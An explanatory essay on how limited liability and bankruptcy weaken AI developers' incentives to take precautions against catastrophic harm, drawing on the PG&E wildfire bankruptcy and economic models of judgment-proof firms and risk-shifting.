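# How limited liability and bankruptcy encourage firms to take extreme risks with AI products

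## What happens when a company owes more than it has

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its debts. Bankruptcy is the court procedure for a company that cannot pay what it owes. Together they limit what a company's owners can lose, however much harm the company does. Economists and lawyers have long argued that this limit encourages firms to take risks they would otherwise refuse. The argument now also applies to advanced AI, where the worst accidents might cost more than any company is worth.

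Suppose an AI developer is worth $100 billion and has no debts. Its product causes $1 trillion of harm, and a court orders it to pay the full amount. The owners lose $100 billion because their shares become worthless. The victims collect at most $100 billion, or ten cents on the dollar, and bear the rest of the loss themselves. If the harm had been $10 trillion, the victims would have collected at most one cent on the dollar, and the owners would still have lost $100 billion. Truncation is a short name for this limit that bankruptcy puts on the owners' losses. It weakens their reason to take precautions (spending or delay that makes harm less likely or less severe), especially against the largest accidents.

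A defendant is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full the damages it owes. This depends on the size of the harm as well as the defendant's wealth, so even a rich company can be judgment-proof. A company with $100 billion can easily pay a $10 billion judgment but not a $1 trillion one. Victims can still win in court against a judgment-proof company, but they cannot collect the full amount they are owed.

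### Limited liability, bankruptcy and the claim itself

Limited liability protects shareholders' personal property. Creditors of a corporation can collect only from the company's assets, whereas creditors of a general partnership can also pursue the partners' houses and savings once the firm's accounts are empty. Shareholders are still liable for wrongs they commit themselves, and owners of small firms often sign personal guarantees to get bank loans. But someone who simply holds shares in a large company can lose only what they paid for them.

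When a company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it stop, and the court collects creditors' claims and oversees the division of the company's property. A US company can liquidate under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, which sells everything and leaves an empty shell, or reorganize under Chapter 11, which keeps the business running under a plan that the affected creditors vote on and a judge confirms. A reorganized company emerges free of most of its old debts. Limited liability would cap the owners' losses even if bankruptcy courts did not exist, but Chapter 11 can also let the business keep earning money after shedding those debts, sometimes with its old owners keeping a stake.

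None of this applies unless the victims have a legal claim. A firm is liable under negligence only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it is liable for harm it caused even if it was careful. Under either rule, an award compensates the victims only if someone pays it.

Economists call the unpaid part an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no say in it. Liability is one of the main ways to make a firm bear such a cost, but in the example above the firm bears only a tenth of it. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. The term came from insurers, who used it for customers who might grow careless about fire once they were insured against it. The developer's victims in effect insure it against everything above $100 billion, though they never agreed to this and receive no premium.

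### The order of payment

Ten cents on the dollar is too hopeful, because a company's market value is not a pile of money. Much of the $100 billion is the price investors put on future profits, and an accident on this scale may destroy those. Victims can collect only from attachable assets, the part of a firm's property that creditors can reach. Suppose these come to $30 billion in cash, chips and buildings, and suppose, more realistically than before, that the developer has some ordinary debts. A US liquidation would then run roughly like this:

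1. Lenders who hold collateral come first. The developer borrowed $10 billion against its data centers, and those lenders take $10 billion.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy itself, mostly lawyers and accountants, come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Say $2 billion in all.
3. Unsecured creditors divide the remaining $18 billion in proportion to their claims. Suppliers and holders of ordinary bonds are owed $8 billion, and the accident victims $1 trillion. Each gets about 1.8 cents on the dollar.
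4. Shareholders take whatever is left, which is nothing.

Accident victims are usually in the third group. They are involuntary creditors, meaning that the firm owes them money although they never agreed to deal with it. A bank can protect itself by refusing to lend, charging more interest or insisting on collateral, but someone hurt by a product she never bought had no such opportunity. The more the company borrows against collateral, the more it must repay before it pays her.

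A company can also file for bankruptcy as soon as it expects the claims, without waiting for a judgment. Someone then has to put a value on thousands of injury claims that no jury has heard.

### Parents and subsidiaries

The most that victims can collect can be far less than the wealth of a corporate group. A parent company is a shareholder of its subsidiary, so limited liability protects it like any other shareholder. If the developer had released its product through a subsidiary holding $1 billion, victims could ordinarily collect only from that $1 billion, not from the group's other $99 billion.

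Courts sometimes set this protection aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. American judges have no single test for it, but they consider whether the parent kept its money and records separate from the subsidiary's, whether it set up the subsidiary with far too little capital for its business, and whether it used the arrangement to commit a fraud or an injustice. They treat piercing as an exception, and a well-advised parent can avoid much of the risk by keeping proper books and putting in a plausible amount of capital. But a parent is also liable for its own acts, so if its own staff built the product or decided to release it, victims may be able to sue the parent directly without piercing the veil.

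### PG&E after the California wildfires

Pacific Gas and Electric, a northern California utility, and its parent, PG&E Corporation, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on January 29, 2019. *Basic Information*, published by the Fire Victim Trust, which now pays the victims, lists the fires that led to the case: the Butte Fire of 2015, about twenty North Bay fires of 2017 and the Camp Fire of 2018. The fires of 2017 and 2018 killed nearly 130 people, and KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, counted more than 81,000 people who had lost relatives, homes or businesses.

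Under a California doctrine called inverse condemnation, a utility whose equipment starts a fire can be liable for property damage even if nobody finds it negligent. PG&E's *Other Contingencies and Commitments* (2021) explains that the courts reason that the whole community benefits from the service and should share the loss, and they assume that a utility can recover the money from its customers. PG&E's liability for burned property was therefore close to strict, and the problem was its ability to pay.

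PG&E entered bankruptcy with an estimated $30 billion in fire liabilities and agreed to settle for $25.5 billion (*PG&E fire victims approve power giant's bankruptcy plan*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). Individual victims were to get $13.5 billion of this, insurers $11 billion and public agencies $1 billion. Victims had sought $36 billion (Hals, Reuters, 2019), but opening demands tend to be high, so that figure is a poor measure of the loss.

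The form of payment also differed. PG&E paid the insurers and the public agencies in cash, while the victims' trust got $6.75 billion in cash, part of it deferred, and the rest in PG&E stock. The stock made the fire victims indirect owners of 22.19% of the company. Three members of the committee representing the victims resigned in protest. Still, more than 85% of the victims who voted accepted the plan, according to a company statement in NS Energy's *PG&E obtains all financing necessary to emerge from Chapter 11*.

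When a federal judge asked how PG&E and the committee representing its victims had arrived at $13.5 billion, they responded with the *Joint Statement of the Debtors and the Official Committee of Tort Claimants* (2020). It describes extensive evidence, including some 75,000 individual claim forms and statistical analyses of past settlements, but states that nobody had agreed the claims were worth $13.5 billion, a number it calls "illustrative". The parties had agreed on a package of cash, stock and the right to sue certain third parties, and they asked the judge to estimate the victims' claims at the value of that package, whatever it turned out to be. The victims would therefore receive what they were owed on paper, but they carried the risks that the stock would fall and that their losses would prove larger than the package.

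At the end of 2020 the stock was worth about $5.95 billion, by the accounts of the Fire Victim Trust (2021), less than the promised $6.75 billion. The trust waited for a better price and sold its roughly 478 million shares in stages. InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments* reports that the last sale brought the total available for victims above $14 billion, more than the nominal settlement. The eventual shortfall arose because the losses were bigger than the fund, not because of the share price. After reviewing the claims under California law, the trust awarded $19.57 billion, and by October 31, 2026 it had paid $13.96 billion of that. The Fire Victim Trust put its final rate at 71.25% and says there will be no further distributions. A state law of September 2026 orders regulators to study the gap but, as CBS News' *Years after 2017 Tubbs Fire, survivors still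 fighting for full compensation* points out, does not immediately require PG&E to fill it.

PG&E's bankruptcy plan paid its general unsecured creditors, including ordinary suppliers, in full and in cash. This was an exception to a generally fair warning from the trustee, Cathy Yanni, who told the Wall Street Journal that "in bankruptcy, no one gets 100%," in an article summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute's *PG&E Fire Victims Will Soon Receive Final Compensation*. The shareholders, who were last in line, kept their shares, though the new stock diluted them. Owners usually keep nothing until unsecured creditors are paid in full, but a class of creditors can vote to accept other terms, and the fire victims did. A rival plan from the bondholders would have wiped the shareholders out, but a lawyer for the victims said it would have a harder time getting through the court.

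The owners therefore lost less than in the simple example, where they lose everything. PG&E's bankruptcy was unusual, however. California needed a working power company, and PG&E could join a new state wildfire fund only if the plan was approved by June 30, 2020, which gave all sides a reason to settle quickly and keep the firm operating. Most of its customers could not switch to another company, so the business was still valuable after the fires. A company whose product has just caused a catastrophe might have much less to give its creditors. The bankruptcy record does not show whether the prospect of bankruptcy had made PG&E less careful in the years before the fires.

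BP, by contrast, stayed out of bankruptcy after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico. It was still paying fifteen years later. In MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, its finance chief puts the 2025 payments on the Gulf settlement at $1.2 billion before tax. Because BP had enough assets to cover the damages, its owners bore each additional dollar of them.

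### Why the law caps owners' losses at all

Legislatures chose to limit liability despite opposition. In 1811 New York enacted what is often called the first modern limited liability statute, and Britain followed in 1855. The main purpose was to raise capital. Railways and factories needed more money than a few rich partners could supply, and a shopkeeper with some savings would not buy railway shares if he could lose his shop when the railway collapsed.

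Limited liability also lets investors spread their money. Under unlimited liability, each additional company an investor owned shares in would add to the risk of ruin, so a prudent person would invest in very few firms and watch their managers closely. When investors can lose only what they paid for their shares, they can hold small stakes in hundreds of companies and ignore most of what those companies do. That makes them more willing to fund ventures that will probably fail, including much new technology.

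Limited liability also makes shares easier to trade. If shareholders owed the company's debts, the risk of holding a share would depend on who the other shareholders were, since creditors would go after the wealthy ones first. Buyers would have to check the other shareholders' finances, and creditors would want a say whenever a rich owner sold to a poor one. With limited liability, a share is the same for every holder, so strangers can trade it on an exchange.

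Hardly anyone disputes limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers, because they could have agreed to the same limit in their contracts with the company. The dispute is over accidents, and it is as old as the British statute. Edward William Cox, an English critic of the change, objected in 1855 that a person who shares in the profits of an enterprise ought to share in its losses, and that the new law would let people do wrong while leaving the injured with no remedy beyond the sum the owners had chosen to put at risk.

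## Theory: why the size of a catastrophe stops mattering to the firm

Cox objected that victims would go unpaid. Economists later asked how limited liability affects the amount owners spend on preventing accidents. Shavell (1986) gave the standard formal answer in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Owners tend to be careless, and beyond a certain point they have no financial reason to prefer a smaller catastrophe to a larger one.

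Suppose an AI product causes harm L, and the owners' stake in the firm is A. The stake is everything they would lose if the firm went bankrupt, including the value of its future business. This is what matters to owners deciding on precautions, even though victims may collect much less. The owners lose L if the firm can pay for the harm and A if it cannot, so their loss is min(L, A), the smaller of the two.

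Now let x be the amount the firm spends on precaution and p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending. The probability falls as x rises, but each further dollar buys less than the one before. Assume for now that the firm is strictly liable and that its managers act for owners who care only about the average outcome. The firm then picks the x that minimizes

x + p(x) · min(L, A)

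whereas the best choice for everyone together, victims included, minimizes

x + p(x) · L

*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) sets out the problem in essentially this form. As long as the firm can pay, the two sums are identical and strict liability works as intended. Once L exceeds A, the firm's sum becomes x + p(x) · A, which does not depend on L.

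The firm spends on precaution until one more dollar lowers its expected loss by one dollar. This happens when −p′(x) · A = 1, where p′(x) is the change in probability per extra dollar. The socially best level of precaution solves −p′(x) · L = 1 instead, so it rises with L, unlike the firm's choice.

### A $3 billion precaution

Suppose the AI developer with a stake of $100 billion has a product with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and $3 billion of extra testing and delay would cut that chance to 0.2%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by 0.8% of $1 trillion, or $8 billion, so it is well worth $3 billion to society. But the firm declines, because its owners would avoid an expected loss of only 0.8% of $100 billion, or $0.8 billion. It would accept only if its stake were about $375 billion or more, because 0.8% of $375 billion is $3 billion.

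The table repeats the sum for other sizes of catastrophe.

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm avoided | Expected loss the owners avoid | Worth $3bn to society? | Worth $3bn to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $0.4bn | $0.4bn | No | No |
| $100bn | $0.8bn | $0.8bn | No | No |
| $500bn | $4bn | $0.8bn | Yes | No |
| $1tn | $8bn | $0.8bn | Yes | No |
| $10tn | $80bn | $0.8bn | Yes | No |

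A judgment-proof firm does not always make the wrong decision. If the harm would be $200 billion, the developer could not pay for it, but the precaution would reduce expected harm by only $1.6 billion, less than it costs, so the firm would be right to refuse. Refusing becomes wrong when the harm passes $375 billion, and the mistake becomes more costly as the harm grows. At $10 trillion, the precaution is worth $80 billion to society but still only $0.8 billion to the firm.

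A firm can usually choose how much to spend on precaution, rather than having to spend a fixed amount or nothing. Suppose every $1.29 billion spent halves the probability of a catastrophe, so that $3 billion still cuts it from 1% to 0.2%. The best amount to spend is then about $3.1 billion for a $1 trillion catastrophe and $7.4 billion for a $10 trillion one. The developer spends nothing in either case, because even the first dollar would save its owners only about 54 cents in expected losses. It would start spending once its stake passed roughly $186 billion. Shavell proves more generally that, under strict liability, injurers with assets below some level take no precaution, and those above it take more as their assets grow.

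Liability is the only incentive in this example. A real developer would also spend money on safety because customers want it or regulators require it.

### Owners who fear ruin

So far the owners have treated a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to losing $1 billion for certain. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a risk of ruin. Economists describe such people with a utility function, U, which measures how well off a person is at each level of wealth. For a risk-averse person, each extra dollar adds less to U than the previous one.

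Shavell's model allows for this. An injurer with assets A, who takes precaution x and would be bankrupt after an accident, has an expected utility of

(1 − p(x)) · U(A − x) + p(x) · U(−x)

The first term covers the case where there is no accident. The second covers the case where an accident has taken all his assets and he has also borne the burden of his precautions, which Shavell treats as effort rather than money. The size of the harm appears in neither term, whatever the shape of U. The result requires only that the owners end up equally poor in every bankruptcy.

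Risk aversion makes the owners more careful. Suppose they have $25 billion outside the firm and a logarithmic utility function, a common choice that treats losing half of one's wealth as equally painful for rich and poor. Bankruptcy would take them from $125 billion to $25 billion. They would pay up to about $1.6 billion for the precaution, twice as much as before but still too little. More risk-averse owners might pay the full $3 billion. But they would pay no more to avoid a $10 trillion catastrophe than a $1 trillion one, because either would leave them with the same $25 billion.

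It is also unclear how much this fear affects a large company's decisions, since its shareholders can spread their money over many firms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which analyzes insurance for frontier AI developers, treats firms as typically risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome.

*A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) finds that if injurers are risk-averse, some who could not pay in full take more precaution than others who could. In its numerical example, the harm is 10, and injurers with assets between 9 and 10 are more careful than those with 15.6 or more, because a rich injurer still has something left after paying and so is hurt less by the loss. This is a good objection to the claim that poorer injurers are always more careless. But in Friehe's model too, any harm beyond an injurer's assets leaves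 the injurer's utility unchanged, so the size of a catastrophe still stops mattering past that point.

The condition that all bankruptcies are equally bad for the owners does not always hold. PG&E's shareholders kept part of their company, and a larger liability might have left them with less. Shareholders with money in the rest of the stock market would probably lose more of it in a $10 trillion catastrophe than in a $1 trillion one. Executives may fear prison or may not want to hurt people. These all give owners or managers some reason to care about the size of the harm, but none comes from the duty to pay damages.

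### Whether to take the risk at all

Shavell argues that the cap distorts both whether a firm does something dangerous and how carefully it does it. His example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that it shouldn't and then spend too little on running it safely.

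The second decision, whether to release the product, can also be far from what is best for society. If the AI developer took the precaution, its product would cost society $5 billion on average, made up of $3 billion for the precaution and $2 billion in expected harm (0.2% of $1 trillion). Releasing the product is therefore worthwhile for society only if its benefits exceed $5 billion. But the developer would skip the precaution and face an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would release any product that earned more than that. If the product earned $2 billion and had no other benefits, the owners would gain $1 billion on average and society as a whole would lose $8 billion.

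The cap also weakens the firm's reason to insure. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full coverage, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne himself. If the developer's 1% risk is annual, a fair premium for full coverage would be $10 billion a year, and $9 billion of that would protect the victims rather than the owners. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no insurance, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets are above a critical level. This is one of his reasons for considering compulsory insurance.

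### Negligence instead of strict liability

Shavell argues that a negligence rule gives judgment-proof firms a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, because enough precaution removes their liability altogether. Under strict liability, precaution only makes it less likely that they will have to pay.

Suppose courts applying a negligence rule would treat the $3 billion precaution as the required level of care. A developer that takes it pays $3 billion and faces no liability. A developer that skips it has a 1% chance of losing its stake, so it will comply if its stake is above $300 billion. Under strict liability, the stake had to be above $375 billion, because even a careful developer kept a 0.2% chance of losing it. For stakes between those two figures, only the negligence rule leads the developer to take the precaution.

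The advantage of negligence over strict liability depends on the risk that remains after the precaution. If the $3 billion cut the probability only from 1% to 0.5%, a firm would need $600 billion at stake to take the precaution under strict liability, but still only $300 billion under negligence. Shavell shows that, in general, firms begin to take proper care under negligence when their assets are below the harm they might cause, and that strict liability would leave firms with the same assets taking too little care.

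But a developer with only $100 billion at stake refuses to take precautions under either negligence or strict liability, because being careless costs it $1 billion on average and complying costs $3 billion. Below the critical level, a firm behaves the same way under both rules.

Negligence can also lose its advantage because of causation. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a careless defendant can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. In the example, a fifth of the accidents would have happened anyway. If a careless developer could prove which ones, its chance of liability would fall from 1% to 0.8%, and the stake needed to make it comply would go back up to $375 billion, the same as under strict liability. They find that negligence with this causation test can do better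 than strict liability, equally well, or worse, depending on the kind of precaution. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) studied risk-averse injurers under the same test. According to Friehe, he found that negligence led to more care than strict liability when care took effort, and to less when it cost money.

All this matters less if courts cannot tell which accidents resulted from carelessness. A court that held the careless developer responsible for every accident would restore the $300 billion threshold, but it would still have to know what proper care was, which may be difficult for a new technology.

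Negligence is also worse at controlling whether firms take on a dangerous activity at all. A developer that has taken the precaution doesn't pay for the remaining accidents, so it ignores their $2 billion of expected harm when deciding whether to release the product. It would release a product worth $4 billion even though the total cost to society is $5 billion. Shavell notes that this happens even when the firm is rich enough to pay for the harm.

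### Making the catastrophe smaller

The precautions discussed so far make an accident less likely, but others reduce the harm it does. Radar, for example, helps a ship avoid a collision, while lifeboats save people after one. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2006) shows that bankruptcy affects these two kinds of precaution very differently.

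In one example, a firm has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 120. If it saves money in a way that doubles the probability of harm, the expected harm rises from 12 to 24 and the firm's expected liability rises from 10 to 20. The firm bears most of the increase, so it has a substantial reason to avoid this. If it saves money in a way that doubles the size of the harm instead, the expected harm again rises from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected liability stays at 10, because the smaller harm would already have taken all its assets.

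If an accident would bankrupt a firm, its owners therefore gain nothing from limiting the damage unless the firm could pay for what remains. Suppose the AI developer could install a reliable way to shut its product down, which would reduce an accident's damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. With a 1% chance of an accident, this would save society $90 billion on average. The owners would save nothing, because the firm would go bankrupt either way, so they would not pay for it.

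The owners might reject a safety measure even if it made the harm affordable. Suppose the developer could spend $2 billion on containment that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $90 billion, which the company could pay in full. Society would avoid $9.1 billion of expected harm, but the owners would refuse because their expected loss would fall by only $0.1 billion, from $1 billion to $0.9 billion.

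### Can bankruptcy make a firm too careful?

The main theoretical objection comes from Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*. Shavell treated precaution as effort, like a driver paying attention to the road. But testing costs money, and victims cannot collect money that a firm has already spent on it. Beard showed that once the model includes this, a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take too little precaution or too much. Shavell had noticed the effect, but in a note in his 1986 paper he called it "not important" and explained that he left it out to keep the analysis simple.

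With this change, a firm facing a catastrophe beyond its means minimizes

x + p(x) · (A − x)

If the catastrophe happens, the firm loses A in total whether or not it spent anything on precaution, so the spending costs the owners money only if there is no catastrophe. Miceli and Segerson describe this as a subsidy because another dollar of precaution costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars, and the victims pay the rest by recovering less.

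For the $3 billion precaution, the subsidy is 0.2% of $3 billion, or $6 million. If the developer takes the precaution, its expected cost is $3 billion plus 0.2% of the remaining $97 billion, or $3.194 billion, compared with $3.2 billion without the subsidy and $1 billion if it does nothing. The precaution was $2.2 billion too expensive for the owners, and the subsidy covers $6 million of that. The subsidy lowers the stake at which they would accept the precaution from $375 billion to a little over $374 billion.

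The subsidy is small because the catastrophe is rare. If the precaution had the same $3 billion cost and the same 0.8-percentage-point effect on the probability, the subsidy would change the developer's decision only when the catastrophe was still at least 73% likely after the precaution.

Beard showed that a firm may spend more on precaution than is good for society, and Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest work out when that happens. They compare the subsidy to precaution with the "harm subsidy", the part of the harm that the firm leaves to its victims. If precautions reduce only the probability of an accident, then at the socially best level one more dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The firm ignores the share of that benefit corresponding to the harm it could not pay for, but it receives a subsidy on that dollar equal to the probability of the accident. Their equations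 therefore imply that, in this case, the firm overspends only if the probability is larger than the unpaid share.

The AI developer fails this test by a wide margin. With $97 billion left to pay for $1 trillion of harm, it ignores about 90 cents of the benefit of a dollar spent on precaution and gets a subsidy of about 0.2 cents. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest are right that a firm can overspend on precaution even when an accident is very unlikely, but for an accident this rare, the firm would have to be able to pay for more than 99.8% of the harm. Their objection is stronger for accidents that are fairly common and cause only slightly more harm than the firm can pay for.

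Whether a firm overspends on precaution also depends on the kind of precaution. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that firms never overspend on measures that only limit the harm. If a measure reduces both the chance of an accident and the harm, as driving more slowly does, the subsidy can cause overspending only if an extra dollar of precaution reduces the harm by less than a dollar. *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, by Friehe and Tabbach, models injurers who choose both effort and spending, and finds that the spending can be excessive under negligence as well as strict liability.

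A firm can overspend on prevention for another reason, which does not depend on the subsidy. The developer in the earlier example refused to spend $2 billion on containment. With containment, an accident would have cost $90 billion, so cutting its probability by one percentage point would have been worth $0.9 billion to society. Without it, an accident would cost the owners their whole $100 billion stake, so the same cut is worth $1 billion to them. They may therefore spend more on prevention than they would have needed to with containment. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this a substitution effect, in which the firm spends too much on making the accident less likely and nothing on making it less severe.

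## Theory: why a riskier strategy can look better

Truncation can weaken precautions, and it can also make owners prefer a dangerous strategy to a safe one, even if the dangerous one loses money on average.

Suppose an AI developer has a net worth of $100 billion, and assume for now that this is all its owners have at stake. It must choose between two strategies for the coming year. The safe strategy earns $10 billion for certain. The risky one has a 98% chance of earning $20 billion and a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs $1 trillion, all of which the developer would owe. The risky strategy loses $0.4 billion on average, because its expected gain is $19.6 billion (98% of $20 billion) and its expected loss is $20 billion (2% of $1 trillion).

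If the developer plays safe, its owners end the year with $110 billion. If it takes the risk, they have a 98% chance of $120 billion and a 2% chance of nothing, which averages $117.6 billion. On average, the risky strategy is $7.6 billion better for the owners but $10.4 billion worse for everyone together. The $18 billion difference is the expected loss that the owners pass to other people, since there is a 2% chance of an accident that would leave $900 billion unpaid.

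### The owners' payoff

Let W be the firm's assets minus everything it owes at the end of the year, so W is negative if the firm cannot pay. Limited liability gives the owners max(W, 0), which is W if the firm is solvent and nothing otherwise. A graph of this payoff is flat at zero for every negative W and then rises dollar for dollar. The payoff is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it.

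Someone with a convex payoff never loses on average from a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes outcomes more dispersed and leaves their average the same. For the owners, the source of any gain is easy to find, because their expected payoff splits into two parts:

E[max(W, 0)] = E[W] + E[max(−W, 0)]

Here E means the probability-weighted average over all outcomes. E[W] is the firm's true average net worth, and E[max(−W, 0)] is the average shortfall, the losses the firm leaves to others. In the example, 117.6 = 99.6 + 18. *Cost-of-capital valuation with risky assets* (2025), a paper on insurance companies, measures the same gap between the owners' payoffs with and without limited liability and calls its present value the value of the limited liability option.

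A mean-preserving spread leaves E[W] unchanged, so it helps the owners only if it increases the shortfall. A spread that only moves probability among outcomes above the bankruptcy point doesn't help them. The table shows this for a firm that starts with a net worth of 100, with all figures in billions of dollars.

| Strategy | True average net worth | Owners' expected payoff | Expected loss passed to others |
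|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 10 for certain | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 50% chance of gaining 110, 50% of losing 90 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 98% chance of gaining 13.3, 2% of losing 150 | 110 | 111 | 1 |
| 98% chance of gaining 20, 2% of losing 1,000 | 99.6 | 117.6 | 18 |
| 98% chance of gaining 20, 2% of losing 10,000 | −80.4 | 117.6 | 198 |

The coin flip has a standard deviation of 100, more than four times that of the gamble that might lose 150, but the owners gain nothing from it because it cannot bankrupt the firm. Limited liability therefore makes owners favor strategies whose worst outcomes fall on someone else, rather than volatility itself. Such a strategy can look very steady in almost every year.

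### Shares as a call option

The standard way to describe this payoff in finance is as a call option, which is the right, without the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price on a set date. Suppose a firm must repay its lenders $60 billion in a year. If its assets are then worth more than that, the shareholders will pay the lenders and keep the rest. If the assets are worth less, the shareholders will leave the firm to the lenders. They are in the same position as someone with an option to buy the whole firm for $60 billion. *On the pricing of corporate debt* (Merton 1973, published 1974) used this comparison to value risky corporate debt.

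An option to buy an asset at a fixed price becomes more valuable as the asset becomes more volatile, because the holder benefits from a rise and can ignore a fall below the fixed price. Merton showed that shares in an indebted firm gain value from volatility in the same way. His result relies on a smooth, lognormal distribution of asset values, in which more variance around the same average always means a larger expected shortfall. A rare catastrophe does not fit that distribution, so its variance can be a poor guide to what the owners gain.

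In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) made the conflict between owners and creditors part of a general account of why firms issue debt and shares. They imagined an owner choosing between two projects with the same average value but different variances. The owner promises to take the steadier project, sells bonds on that promise, and then takes the more volatile one. His shares gain exactly as much value as the bonds lose. Economists use the term risk-shifting for choosing a riskier strategy because others bear part of its losses. Jensen and Meckling compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own liability is limited to a very small stake.

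They also showed that the owner can gain by switching to a project that is worse on average, if the amount he takes from the creditors exceeds the fall in the firm's total value. The AI developer meets this condition. It shifts $18 billion of losses to others while the total value falls by $10.4 billion, so the owners are $7.6 billion better off.

The economists Fama and Miller had constructed a similar example in 1972 but thought such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice, because investments that raise a firm's value usually also make it better able to pay its debts. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question, and many studies of banks and indebted firms have since examined it. Fama and Miller's objection is reasonable for ordinary investments but weaker for a strategy whose main attraction is that someone else would pay for its worst outcome.

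Accident claims make the problem larger than debt does because they have no fixed limit. A lender can lose no more than it lent plus interest, which limits how much loss the owners can shift onto lenders. The risky strategy itself creates accident claims, so the problem can arise even for a developer with no debt, like the one in the example.

### Owners who dislike risk

So far, we have assumed that the owners care only about average outcomes. If they are risk-averse, they will give more weight to the 2% chance of ruin, but they may still make the same decision.

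Moderately risk-averse owners would still choose the risky strategy. If their utility is the square root of their wealth, their expected utility is 0.98 × √120, or about 10.74, from the risky strategy and √110, or about 10.49, from the safe one. They would prefer the safe strategy only if it gave them more than about $115 billion for certain.

Owners with logarithmic utility are more cautious. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so suppose bankruptcy leaves them with $1 billion rather than nothing. The safe strategy then gives them a utility of ln 110, or 4.700, and the risky one gives an expected utility of 0.98 × ln 120 + 0.02 × ln 1, or 4.692. They narrowly reject the risk. They would accept it if bankruptcy left them with $1.6 billion, or if they had $25 billion outside the firm, like the owners in the earlier precaution example.

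These numbers illustrate a general theorem from *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025). The paper studies people who can fall back on something else if a gamble turns out badly, with limited liability as one example. If the fallback is worth k and the gamble's outcome is worth v, the person receives max(v, k), which is a convex function of v. The paper proves that a fallback always makes a person less risk-averse, in the sense that anyone who would prefer a gamble to a sure thing without the fallback would also prefer the gamble with it.

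The theorem assumes that the value of the fallback is independent of how the gamble turns out, so it may not hold for shareholders whose other investments would suffer in the same catastrophe.

The idea is much older than the proof. Curello and colleagues quote Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that joint-stock companies attracted people who "would, upon no account, hazard their fortunes in any private copartnery".

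A firm may also be able to choose how large a risk to take. Gollier, Koehl and Rochet (1997), in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, model a risk-averse firm that decides how much to invest in a risky project. They find that the firm always invests more under limited liability than it would if its owners were fully liable, and that it invests as much as it can if its value is below a certain positive level.

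However, in a 1993 working paper, *Risk-Taking Behaviour With Expected Utility and Limited Liability*, the same three economists report that giving the firm more equity does not necessarily reduce the risk it takes. Extra equity gives the owners more to lose, but richer people are often more willing to gamble a given sum.

### Lenders can charge for risk, accident victims cannot

Lenders usually know that owners have these incentives. In Jensen and Meckling's model, bondholders who expect the owner to switch to the volatile project pay less for the bonds. The bondholders then lose nothing on average, and the owner bears the whole cost of his incentive to switch. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur had invested $10,000.

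An owner in this position has good reason to limit his own choices. He can accept covenants, which are loan terms that restrict things like dividends and further borrowing, or he can pay an auditor to check the firm's conduct. But Jensen and Meckling doubt that covenants could remove the problem. The terms would have to cover most of the firm's operations, and managers constantly make new decisions, so the bondholders would almost have to run the company themselves.

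Accident victims are involuntary creditors, so they cannot impose terms on the firm. The discipline on owners that Jensen and Meckling describe depends on creditors who can refuse to lend. Without that discipline, the owners keep what they gain by shifting risk to the victims.

Lenders could protect the victims indirectly by making the risky strategy more expensive for the developer, but the effect may be small. Suppose the developer also borrowed $50 billion without collateral and invested it, so that it had $150 billion of assets and still had a net worth of $100 billion. After the accident, creditors owed $1.05 trillion would share the $150 billion and recover about 14 cents on the dollar. The lenders would lose about $43 billion. To cover a 2% chance of that loss, they would ask for roughly $0.9 billion in extra interest. This would reduce the owners' advantage from the risky strategy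 from $7.6 billion to $6.7 billion, so they would still choose it. Lenders with enough collateral would not ask for the extra interest. Lenders could instead forbid the risky strategy, which would also protect the victims, but their incentive to do so depends on their own $43 billion loss and not on the $857 billion that the victims would lose.

Customers may also pay less, and employees such as executives may demand higher salaries, if they think a firm might go bankrupt. Jensen and Meckling give the example of computer buyers, who depend on the manufacturer for maintenance and new software. These pressures depend on how likely the firm is to fail, not on how much harm it would leave uncompensated.

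A contract can also discourage risk-taking by reducing what owners gain from success. *Optimal Capital Structure for Life Insurance Companies Offering Surplus Participation* (2025) models life insurers that must share their surplus with policyholders. The policyholders' share costs the owners more as the insurer's assets grow, so the owners' payoff is no longer convex, and their incentive to take more risk virtually disappears for contracts of up to 50 years. Taxes and bankruptcy costs also weaken the incentive, especially for shorter contracts. But the AI developer's owners would have to give up about 78% of the extra $10 billion that the risky strategy earns before they preferred the safe one.

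### A valuable future

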